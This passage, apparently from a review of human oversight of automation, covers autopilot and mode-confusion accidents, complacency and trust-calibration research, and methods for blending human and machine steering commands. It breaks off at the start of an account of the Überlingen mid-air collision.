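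Bainbridge had warned of such hidden correction, known as silent compensation. If *d* is the correction the aircraft needs and *u* is the most that the autopilot can apply, then

*uncorrected disturbance = 0 while d ≤ u, and d − u once d > u*

The crew therefore sees level wings until the autopilot reaches its limit. A pilot who then disconnects the autopilot must supply all of *d* at once, not only the part that has become visible.

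The 747's autopilot could turn the control wheel only about 23 degrees. The aircraft began to roll to the right, and the captain disconnected the autopilot while the crew were still working on the engine problem. The aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged, at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. In its 1986 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and cited over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

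### Air Inter 148 and a number with two meanings

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had been descending at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the appropriate rate.

Pilots of the A320 could specify a descent as an angle or as a vertical speed, using the same knob and the same small window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The approach called for an angle of about 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet per minute, that angle gives a descent rate of

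*14,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet per minute*

A pilot who dialled in 33 in vertical-speed mode would have commanded the fatal descent. The French commission of inquiry considered confusion between the two modes among the most likely explanations but could not prove it, because the crew might instead have set the wrong value.

The aircraft began its descent at about 5,000 feet and hit the mountain at about 2,600. At 3,300 feet per minute, that takes about 44 seconds. The instruments showed the excessive rate throughout, so the pilots had the information and some time to act on it. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits. The radiotherapy machine Therac-25 also had confusing modes (see the section on medical devices).

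### China Airlines 140 and opposite commands

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. The crew then switched on the autopilot while the aircraft was still in that mode, and the autopilot commanded a climb.

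The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent. The column moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal tail in the opposite direction, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit. For about half a minute the two commands largely cancelled each other, so the aircraft's path gave little hint of how far the tail had moved. (The section on steering together gives formulas for how systems combine human and machine commands.)

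The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the tail stayed where it was. When the captain took over and tried to climb, the extra engine power raised the nose still further, to more than 50 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The first officer probably believed that pushing the column would make the aircraft descend or disconnect the autopilot. At that height in go-around mode, it did neither. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that Airbus had already offered a modification that would let a firm push disconnect the autopilot, but the airline had not yet installed it.

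### The *Royal Majesty* and the loose cable

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Within an hour the cable to its satellite-navigation aerial came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed but does not correct for drift from wind and current. The receiver gave a brief audible alarm and showed the letters "DR" in small type. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions.

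More than 33 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt. The ship had drifted an average of only half a mile per hour, too slowly for anyone on the bridge to feel.

The National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report describes several checks that failed. The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead reckoning, but the receiver was now using the same compass and speed data, so the two agreed. The officers plotted the receiver's positions regularly without comparing them with those from the ship's other radio-navigation system. One officer mistook a buoy on the radar for the one he expected. Another reported passing the next buoy although he had not seen it. In the last hours, lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the planned route, but the officers kept to the course.

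The accident is only loosely another case of silent compensation, because dead reckoning replaced the missing data without correcting the ship's drift. The effect on the crew was similar, since the display kept showing a plausible position, whereas a blank screen would have alerted them.

### Norman's case for better feedback

The psychologist Donald Norman used the loss of engine power on China Airlines 006 as the first example in *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper he presented in 1989 and published in 1990. Norman (1989) argues that poor feedback causes the trouble that people blame on too much automation.

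He supports this with a thought experiment. A captain hands the controls to an autopilot on one flight and to a first officer on another, and both times something gradually pulls the aircraft to one side. The captain is equally out of the control loop on both flights. But the first officer would probably mention that the aircraft needed more and more correction and wonder why, whereas the autopilot would keep correcting without alerting the captain until it could no longer compensate.

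A real incident from 1987 resembles the second flight. An airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot was compensating for the imbalance. The flight engineer noticed an odd fuel reading and mentioned it without understanding it. His remark prompted the captain to look round the cockpit, and he saw that the control wheel had turned to one side. They found the leak when the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

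Norman also gave an example of feedback failing without automation. In 1979 a small airliner crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer had remarked that they were too low and received no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. The case also weakens the thought experiment, which depends on a human colleague who speaks up and is understood. When United Airlines simulated such incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise it and correct the situation, and a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground.

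Like Bainbridge, Norman wanted automation to report unusual corrections, but he wanted the reports to be continuous and informal, like a colleague's. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such a system. He thought single-threshold alarms were a poor substitute because they had multiplied and were often unreliable.

### Would better feedback have been enough?

Critics can reply that no display helps a person who is not paying attention. The turned control wheel on the 747 and the letters "DR" on the *Royal Majesty* were plainly visible. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reports that many pilots worried that very reliable equipment could lead to complacency. Werfelman (2014), in *What Were They Thinking*, describes a study that found pilots' minds tend to wander when flights go smoothly. Some pilots who told Hutchins and colleagues that they did not always check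 the mode display wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

Norman had anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that the information was technically available in his examples but objected that nothing had drawn the crew's attention to it. People can notice a message that interrupts them even when they are looking elsewhere. Such a message could well have saved the 747, whose crew were busy with the engine and had several minutes before the autopilot reached its limit. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers would have had more than a day to respond to a persistent alarm. But they also disregarded the lookouts, who were colleagues speaking up, as Norman recommended.

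At Strasbourg, the best remedy was to make the two settings look different, which helps when the crew enters a value and does not depend on anyone's vigilance afterwards. Nagoya fits neither explanation well, because the captain had noticed the mode and the first officer was pushing hard on the column. A warning that the tail was moving might have helped them, but the modification the airline had not installed would have let the pilot override the autopilot.

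The evidence therefore best supports Norman's case for feedback when a fault builds up slowly and the crew still have time to act on a message. It supports less strongly his claim that too much automation is not to blame. Sarter and Woods agree with him about poor feedback, but the first remedy they propose for mode confusion is to reduce the number and complexity of the modes. They also found that pilots simplified the system for themselves by relying on a few familiar modes, which worked until an unusual situation required a different one.

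Norman later put more weight on inattention. Writing about automated cars that need a driver ready to take over, he recalled arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent.

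## Measuring what people lose outside the control loop, 1993 to 2026

Investigators blamed accidents on complacency long before anyone measured it. NASA's database of incidents reported by flight crews had a code for complacency, defined as a self-satisfied loss of vigilance based on an unjustified belief that all is well. Labeling an incident this way afterward does not show how often the pilot should have checked. In the early 1990s, a group at the Catholic University of America in Washington reproduced the problem in a laboratory, where they controlled how often the machine failed.

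### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with a total of 40 people. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment with 24 adults that was very probably the first of these two.

Each person had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. The third task was to watch four gauges for faults, and a computer did most of that. When the computer detected that a pointer had strayed, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers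 told people that the automation was imperfect and that they had to back it up, but also to focus on the other two tasks.

Every 10-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the people the computer was consistent, detecting either 14 faults in every block or 9 in every block. For the other half it alternated between 14 and 9. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In all eleven later blocks, the people with the alternating computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate in the consistent group stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the consistent group improved but still detected fewer faults than the alternating group.

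When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the faults the computer missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Mackworth's observers missed signals even when they had nothing else to do, so the two effects are probably different. In the cockpit simulation, people seem to have moved their attention to the tasks that obviously needed it. The researchers suggested that people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and stop testing that opinion. The set-up may have contributed, because an undetected fault disappeared after ten seconds, and someone who was not looking might never have learned of it.

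Within the consistent group, detection did not differ significantly between people whose computer caught 14 faults and those whose computer caught 9. This result fits poorly with the common claim that higher reliability makes people complacent, because detection here depended on whether reliability stayed constant. However, the groups were small, and even the better computer missed one fault in eight, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft.

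Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. Someone with three tasks must sometimes look away from the gauges, so even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some faults. To call people complacent, a researcher has to show that they checked less often than the failure rate warranted. The 1993 experiments did not establish how often people should have checked, but the 1992 report contains a partial answer. The group that caught more faults did just as well at tracking and fuel management, so the other group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing worse at those tasks.

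Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both novices and experts become complacent when using automation, and that simple practice does not cure it. They found a related problem, automation bias, in people who use computers that give advice. These people overlook problems the computer does not flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person to check the computer does not necessarily help.

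Some people seem more prone to complacency than others. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a 2001 experiment in which 40 students first answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. Those whose answers suggested a tendency to complacency did worse at monitoring an automated system and at a manual tracking task.

### What people stop understanding

A person may notice a failure and still not know what to do about it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people make decisions about a car journey. They compared five levels of control:

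- The person decided without help.
- The system gave advice.
- The system acted if the person agreed.
- The system acted unless the person objected.
- The system did everything.

When the expert system failed, people had to make the decisions alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and intermediate levels of automation reduced this delay. Endsley and Kiris also found that people under full automation perceived the basic facts about as well as before but understood less of what they meant.

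Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a route must relate the facts to one another, while a person watching a computer choose can read the same facts without relating them. If they are right, someone can look at the correct display the whole time and still be out of the loop, so making people look is only part of the remedy.

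Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, looked more closely at which tasks a person should keep. They divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defined ten levels by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students then had to eliminate coloured boxes moving across a screen before they reached the centre, and there were too many to eliminate them all. To simulate failures, the researchers returned full manual control to the students for a minute at a time. In other trials, they froze the display at random moments and asked questions to test situation awareness.

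Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when they and the computer devised strategies together. They let the most boxes reach the centre under purely manual control.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) gives a fuller account that includes the minutes of manual control. Leaving implementation to the computer helped most in normal operation but made the students worse at recovering when the automation failed. They understood the situation better and had a lower workload when the computer selected the options. This complicates the argument from passive processing, because actively selecting options should have kept them informed. Perhaps choosing among boxes took attention away from the rest of the screen.

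### Which stage to automate

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that many later experiments used. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels had described a single decision. The new model divides a task into four stages of information processing, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. A car approaching an obstacle illustrates them:

| Stage | Example |
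|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar measures the distance to the obstacle |
| Analysing information | A computer works out the time to impact |
| Selecting an action | The computer chooses to brake |
| Implementing the action | The computer applies the brakes |

A collision warning automates the first two stages and leaves the other two to the driver, while emergency braking automates all four. Under the model, designers should judge each choice first by its effect on the person, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

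Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They used these stages to rank each design by its degree of automation, which rises when a computer takes on later stages or does more within a stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness also fell and performance was worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

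The losses seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and selected an action. In a car, this is the difference between showing the driver the time to impact and deciding to brake. A plausible reason is that a driver who still has to choose must keep understanding the situation. But there is little evidence that the losses begin at exactly this point. The students in Endsley and Kaber's study understood more when the computer selected the action, and their recovery suffered when they no longer carried out the actions themselves.

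Most of this evidence also came from simplified laboratory tasks. In a paper first published in 2019, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they had looked for the trade-off in realistic process-control work with trained operators and could not find it. They doubted that findings from simple tasks apply to complex workplaces. Skilled operators have procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge about the plant, all of which might help them recover when automation fails.

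Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. They argued that it used an unsuitable kind of automation, had no measure of routine performance, assessed situation awareness badly and may have had too few participants. They also noted that the operators' own ratings gave the trade-off some support. The lack of a routine performance measure is the most serious objection, because it means the study measured only one side of the trade-off. Even so, the reply shows only that the experiment was inconclusive, and anyone who wants to apply the 2014 threshold to a power station still needs evidence from a similar setting.

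The recent literature on human oversight also does not settle whether these results hold for current AI systems. Saghafian and colleagues repeated in 2025 that reliable automation lowers vigilance, a problem Endsley calls the automation conundrum. But they analysed twelve articles from a November 2022 literature search, and they summarised design advice rather than testing how people supervise newer systems.

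### Matching trust to capability

How closely people check a machine depends partly on how far they trust it. In the most influential account of this, published in 2004, John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as a person's attitude towards a machine they depend on in uncertain situations. They argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

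*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) named two ways people misjudge how much to rely on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, often because of false alarms. Both are hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose an alarm goes off in 99 per cent of dangerous situations and 1 per cent of safe ones, and one situation in a thousand is dangerous. In 100,000 situations there will be 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. A person who learns to ignore the alarm is responding to the evidence, but will be at risk when the danger is real.

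Lee and See also distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how precisely trust reflects differences in a system's capability. A driver might correctly believe a steering assistant works well on most motorway journeys and still trust it too much at road works. Endsley likewise distinguished general confidence in a system from confidence in it at a particular moment, and listed time pressure, workload and how recently the system failed among the influences on trust.

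People do not always lose trust in automation as soon as it fails. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could let a computer sort characters into letters and numbers while they did another task. The proportion of students who used the computer did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the computer throughout the failure. Some may not have noticed the failure, and others may have thought the computer was still worth using because the other task kept them busy.

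Calibrated trust alone would not guarantee safety either. Suppose a driver correctly believes that an assistant will fail once in 10,000 hours. The driver has little reason to expect a failure in the next minute, but a failure in that minute could still be fatal. Calibrated trust means knowing how likely a failure is, but how often to check also depends on how bad the failure would be and how much time there would be to correct it.

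### Rarer failures and fewer rescues

More reliable automation can make each failure more dangerous and still reduce the total harm. Let *f* be the number of failures in a million hours of use and *r* the probability that the person recovers from a failure before it causes an accident. Then

*accidents per million hours = f × (1 − r)*

The recovery probability *r* may fall as failures become rarer, because the supervisor checks less often, understands less and gets less practice. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

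| Invented system | Failures per million hours | Chance of recovery | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Slightly better | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Much better | 10 | 50% | 5 |

With either new system, a failure is five times as likely to end in an accident as with the old one. The slightly better system doubles the number of accidents because its failures have become only two and a half times rarer. The much better system halves it. In general, a new system reduces accidents if

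*f(new) / f(old) < (1 − r(old)) / (1 − r(new))*

With these recovery rates, failures must fall below a fifth of their old number, or 20 per million hours. The more often people recovered from the old system's failures, the more reliable its replacement has to be. The damage complacency can do is limited, because even if people stopped recovering from failures altogether (*r(new)* = 0), a system with fewer than 10 failures per million hours would still cause fewer accidents than the old one.

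The gauge-watching experiment allows a similar comparison with real numbers. One consistent computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block and left two for the person. The alternating computer left two in one block and seven in the next, an average of 4.5. A person who caught 80 per cent of those would miss 0.9 per block. To do equally well with the more reliable computer, a person would have to catch 55 per cent of the two faults it left, and below that rate the pair would miss more faults. People's detection rates did not differ significantly between the two consistent computers, so the more reliable one was better because it left two faults instead of seven.

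The formula assumes that all failures are equally serious and that people use the new system as they used the old one, but both assumptions may be wrong. Engineers tend to remove the failures they understand, so those that remain may be stranger and harder to correct. People may also use a more reliable system for longer or in more difficult conditions. For example, a nurse who trusts an infusion pump might leave the bedside for longer, which would lower *r* further.

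The recovery probability is also hard to measure when failures are rare. Endsley cites figures showing that Google's self-driving test cars averaged 1,244 miles between disengagements (when automated driving stops and the person takes over) in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. Test drivers therefore had less than a quarter as many takeovers per mile to learn from, and researchers had fewer to study.

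The simplest mistake is to assume that people will rescue the new system as often as they rescued the old one. In the invented example, the much better system would have five accidents per million hours, but an engineer who kept the old recovery rate of 90 per cent would predict one.

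## Human and machine steering together, 2000 to 2026

If drivers take back control poorly after only watching, designers can try to keep them steering. Continuous shared control does this and also avoids sudden handovers, but designers must then decide how to combine the driver's and the machine's steering commands when they disagree.

### The horse and the rider

Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, proposed horse riding as a model for automated vehicles. Most of them worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and they wanted an alternative to cockpits in which pilots supervise the automation without physical contact with it. They asked readers to imagine cycling through a crowded park, late for an appointment, and having to stop every time they needed the map. A mounted policeman crossing the same park can look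 elsewhere because his horse avoids trees and people by itself, and he can still feel what it is doing through the saddle and reins.

A rider can direct a horse closely on a tight rein or let it choose its own path on a loose one. A horse that is unsure where to go may slow down and try to get the rider's attention. In a vehicle built on this model, a driver would take more direct control by gripping an active joystick or similar device more tightly, and would feel through it where the vehicle was heading.

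Flemisch and his colleagues warned that riders must stay vigilant and need substantial training. A horse will normally avoid a wall even when its rider isn't watching, but a steering assistant in today's cars won't if it only follows lane markings. A driver who gives such a car a loose rein therefore can't rely on it to avoid obstacles.

### What the driver feels

In haptic shared control, a person and a machine both exert forces on one control, such as a steering wheel, and the position of that control alone steers the vehicle (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011, *Haptic shared control*). A motor pulls the wheel towards the angle the machine has calculated. The driver can feel the pull and go along with it, ignore it or resist it.

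The motor can act like a spring of stiffness *k(m)* centred on the machine's angle *θ(m)*. The driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, with stiffness *k(h)* and a preferred angle *θ(h)*. Ignoring the wheel's own tendency to return to the centre, it settles where the two torques balance:

*θ = (k(h) × θ(h) + k(m) × θ(m)) / (k(h) + k(m))*

Suppose the driver wants to keep the wheel straight and the machine's motor pulls it towards 10 degrees left. If the driver's arms and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel settles at 5 degrees. If the driver tenses until their arms are three times as stiff as the motor, it settles at 2.5 degrees, and if the driver relaxes completely, it goes to 10. The driver therefore changes the division of control by tensing or relaxing, as a rider does by tightening or loosening the reins.

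The driver can overrule the machine as long as the motor's force stays below what the driver can exert. Abbink and his co-authors call the strength of the machine's pull the level of haptic authority. A stronger pull corrects errors better but is harder to overpower. They found that experimenters had mostly set the level by trial and error. The results were still often good. In a 2005 experiment by Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie, drivers with guidance followed the lane at least 30 per cent more accurately and needed 29 per cent less visual attention for the task.

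Haptic guidance comes close to the continuous feedback that Norman wanted, because a driver can feel a pull on the wheel without looking at the instruments.

### When the guidance disappears

In a study published in 2015, researchers at Delft University of Technology used a driving simulator to test whether drivers come to depend on this help. Thirty-two people aged 23 to 38 each drove the same 12-kilometre route five times, once without guidance and once with each of four kinds. The car kept to 100 km/h automatically on an empty single-lane road, and drivers also had to click a button when red squares appeared. The researchers told them that the guidance might shut down. It did so near the end of each guided drive, about 1.5 seconds before a bend.

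Two of the systems guided the driver continuously, one twice as strongly as the other. The other two acted only when the car was predicted to stray more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. One of these stopped when the predicted error fell back below half a metre, while the other kept guiding until the car was nearly centred.

| Guidance | Average distance from lane centre before the shutdown | Largest distance in an early bend, guidance available | Largest distance in a matching bend after the shutdown |
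|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Beyond 0.5 m only | 0.21 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Beyond 0.5 m, then back to the centre | 0.19 m | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.16 m | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.14 m | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The strongest guidance produced the best steering while it worked and the worst after it stopped. Some drivers resisted it and others almost let go of the wheel, so having their hands on the wheel did not guarantee that they were steering. Letting go would have been reasonable, since the strong system alone would have kept the car an average of 0.16 metres from the centre, closer than the average unaided driver.

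The researchers considered the after-effect less dangerous than driving without guidance. After the shutdown, drivers used to the strong system on average came no closer than 3.7 seconds to crossing the lane's edge, while unaided drivers had come within 2.4 seconds during the earlier part of the drive. But that earlier part lasted about six and a half minutes and the stretch after the shutdown only 14 seconds, so unaided drivers had many more chances to come close. In the same bend, unaided drivers stayed at least 5.2 seconds from the edge. The after-effect faded within seconds, but it might have mattered more with traffic in the next lane.

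Drivers usually noticed when continuous guidance was gone, but most could not tell when the systems that acted only beyond half a metre were gone, because those had rarely been active. These systems prevented large errors about as well as continuous guidance and left no measurable after-effect, but some drivers found the simpler system's abrupt pushes annoying.

### Averaging two commands

Many robots and powered wheelchairs combine commands in software instead of on a steering wheel. The usual formula is a weighted average:

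*u = (1 − a) × h + a × m*

Here *h* is the person's command, *m* is the machine's, *u* is the command the vehicle carries out, and *a* is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a simple version in which *a* is constant and a robot blends the operator's joypad commands with those of an obstacle-avoidance program. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) points out that the formula describes traded control if *a* can only be 0 or 1.

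The haptic wheel follows the same formula, with *a = k(m) / (k(h) + k(m))*, but the driver feels the machine's command and can change *a* by tensing. Someone using an ordinary joystick can tell what the machine contributed only from how the vehicle moves.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, showed that averaging two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. The person steers to pass 2 metres to its left, or −2, and the machine steers to pass 2 metres to its right, or +2. With equal shares,

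*u = 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0*

and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. Either command alone would have avoided it.

Changing the shares does not help much. Suppose the centre of the vehicle must pass at least 1.5 metres from the centre of the obstacle. Since *u = −2 + 4a*, the vehicle hits the obstacle whenever *a* lies between 0.125 and 0.875. Below that range the person is steering almost alone, and above it the machine overrides a safe choice. With a haptic wheel, the driver's arms would have to be more than seven times as stiff as the motor to pass safely on the left. A driver who felt the opposing pull would probably steer further left to compensate, but that uses up part of the time budget.

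Averaging the human's and machine's steering commands is safe if every command between them is also safe. This is usually true of small corrections within an empty lane, which may be why haptic guidance worked well in the Delft simulator. An obstacle splits the safe paths into two groups, and the paths between those groups hit the obstacle.

A collision guard that ignores unsafe commands from the person would not prevent this crash, because the person's command was safe. The guard would have to check the blended command instead, and if it rejected that command, it would still have to choose left or right.

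*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) gives an example in which a guard causes a problem. A crowd is waiting in a corridor for a lift, and a robot has to reach a service lift beyond them. The robot's operator hears that the crowd's lift is coming, realises the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The guard rejects the command because people are in the way, so the robot moves to the side and gets caught at the edge of the crowd as people board.

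### Working out where the person is going

Trautman's crash happens because the machine chooses its path without accounting for which side the person prefers. In 2013 Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa published a method for robot arms that estimates the person's goal from their movements so far. The robot then plans its own route to that goal and blends its command with the person's, giving its own more weight when the estimate is more certain. In the obstacle example, if the estimate were correct, both commands would steer left of the obstacle, and any average of the two would be safe. Their user study suggested that the best level of help depended on the situation and the person.

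Trautman objected that such methods can use the same evidence twice. The person's movements determine the machine's plan, and the formula then averages that plan with the same movements. This may give the movements more weight than they deserve, which is a particular problem if they were a mistake.

A 2015 method by Shervin Javdani and colleagues assigns a probability to each possible goal and chooses the action with the best expected result across all of them. If a user might be reaching for either of two cups that stand close together, the robot arm can start moving towards both. In a user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input than with a method that estimates one goal and then blends the user's commands with the robot's. Their ratings were mixed because some disliked having less control.

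Both methods need to know the possible goals in advance. In 2018 Siddharth Reddy, Dragan and Sergey Levine replaced this knowledge with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. Their program rates the available actions, discards those rated too low, and carries out the remaining one closest to the person's command. They tested it with people landing a simulated spacecraft and a real drone. Because the program selects one action instead of averaging two, it need not steer down the middle, but it can still choose badly if its learned ratings are wrong.

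Trautman's own remedy is to plan for both parties together. The machine keeps several safe paths in consideration and scores each by how good it is and how well it agrees with the path the person seems to want. With invented numbers, suppose the machine rates the right-hand path 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4. A simple version of his agreement term multiplies each rating by *exp(−d² / 4)*, where *d* is the distance in metres between that path and the person's:

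*right: 0.6 × exp(−4² / 4) ≈ 0.011*

*left: 0.4 × exp(0) = 0.4*

The joint choice is clearly the left-hand path, although the machine rated the right-hand path slightly higher. Trautman proved that averaging is in general worse than this joint choice if either party has more than one plausible path. The proof takes the machine's probabilities as given, so a machine that has failed to detect an obstacle can still choose a path through it. He ran no experiments in the 2015 paper and acknowledged that whether the approach would be useful in practice remained an open question.

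In 2025 Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested shared control in a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands. An AI "copilot" helped users steer a cursor or a robotic arm. With its help, a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times his unassisted rate and moved blocks with the arm, which he could not do alone. This is good evidence that shared control can help when a person's own commands are weak and noisy. It is weaker evidence about driving, because only one participant had paralysis and the tasks had few possible targets. A driver's options are more varied, and a wrong guess about them can be fatal within seconds.

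### How the combination itself can fail

The obstacle crash can happen without a faulty part or a mistake by the driver, so an engineer who checked the driver and the machine separately would miss it. In *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Monkhouse (2022) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis to search for such failures. Engineers use this existing safety method to look for dangerous interactions between the parts of a system as well as faults in the parts.

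Her worked example is a highway assistant that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, while the driver remains responsible for safety. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the accidents to prevent and the driving skills the journey needs. For each skill, record whether the driver, the machine or both perform it, monitor it and keep it safe.
2. Draw a diagram of how commands and information flow between driver, machine and car, and mark the commands that more than one skill can influence.
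3. Ask of each shared command whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or continued for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about. The causes may lie in the controls, the car's response, what driver or machine understands, or how quickly they respond.

The first step shows that the machine keeps the car in its lane, while the driver is mainly responsible for avoiding obstacles. Both require steering. In the third step, Monkhouse considers them together and finds that the machine may pull the car back to the centre of the lane while the driver steers round something that has fallen off a lorry. She lists 18 dangerous commands, eight of them for steering.

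The most obvious failure of this kind is when human and machine make opposing corrections, as in the Nagoya crash, but corrections in the same direction can also be dangerous. Monkhouse describes how a driver and an assistant can both steer away from a hazard, so that the car turns more sharply than either would have turned it alone and leaves the lane or becomes unstable.

The driver and the assistant can also misinterpret each other's steering. In one of Monkhouse's scenarios, the driver sees an object far ahead and then feels the wheel move. The driver assumes that the assistant has detected the object and is steering round it, but it is only correcting the car's position in the lane. Haptic guidance allows this mistake because a pull on the wheel conveys direction and strength but not the reason for the pull. In the opposite case, the driver nudges the wheel by accident, and the assistant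 treats the nudge as a deliberate override and switches off, leaving nobody steering unless the driver notices.

An accidental nudge of the wheel can also make it unclear whether the driver or the automation has authority. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of deciding who is in charge: the driver presses a button, the automation takes over when it predicts a collision, or the driver tenses or relaxes on a haptic wheel. Pressing a button is unambiguous but takes a deliberate act, whereas tensing is quick but may be unintentional. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. A car that gives full control to anyone who grabs the wheel would swerve. Ignoring the driver would be safer in that case, but disastrous if the driver was right and the machine was wrong, as with MCAS,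 the automatic system that repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

Monkhouse turns each scenario into a design requirement. To prevent accidental switching off, the manufacturer would specify how hard and for how long a driver must steer to cancel the assistant, and would make the assistant's current state obvious at all times. But a steering threshold high enough to exclude every accidental nudge may also delay a real emergency manoeuvre.

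Her analysis can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur. She calls it a proof of concept, and engineers have yet to show that it works in ordinary product development. It also seems better suited to failures within a single manoeuvre than to habits that build up over months of driving.

Such habits matter because each party can adapt to the other. A machine that estimates goals from a person's movements changes its help as those movements change, while the person learns to move differently to get the help they want. The estimate can then become wrong even if it was accurate in testing. Drivers may also respond to better steering by going faster, which the Delft experiment could not detect because it fixed the speed. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) let drivers choose their own speed in a simulator. Drivers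 went about 7 km/h faster on average with continuous guidance than without it. Guidance that acted only when the car was about to stray too far from its path caused no significant increase in speed.

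## Aircraft accidents at the handover of control, 2002 to 2026

Trautman's obstacle problem, in which two safe steering commands combine to cause a collision, has a counterpart in aviation. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were cruising at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing paths. Two safeguards could have kept them apart, but each crew followed a different one, and the aircraft collided near Überlingen.

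### Überlingen and the opposite instructions

The two safeguards were a controller in Zurich, who was responsible for both aircraft, and TCAS, a collision-avoidance system on board each aircraft that works independently of controllers. TCAS first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, the units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The controller could not see those instructions.

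The times below come from the German accident investigators, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time left | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
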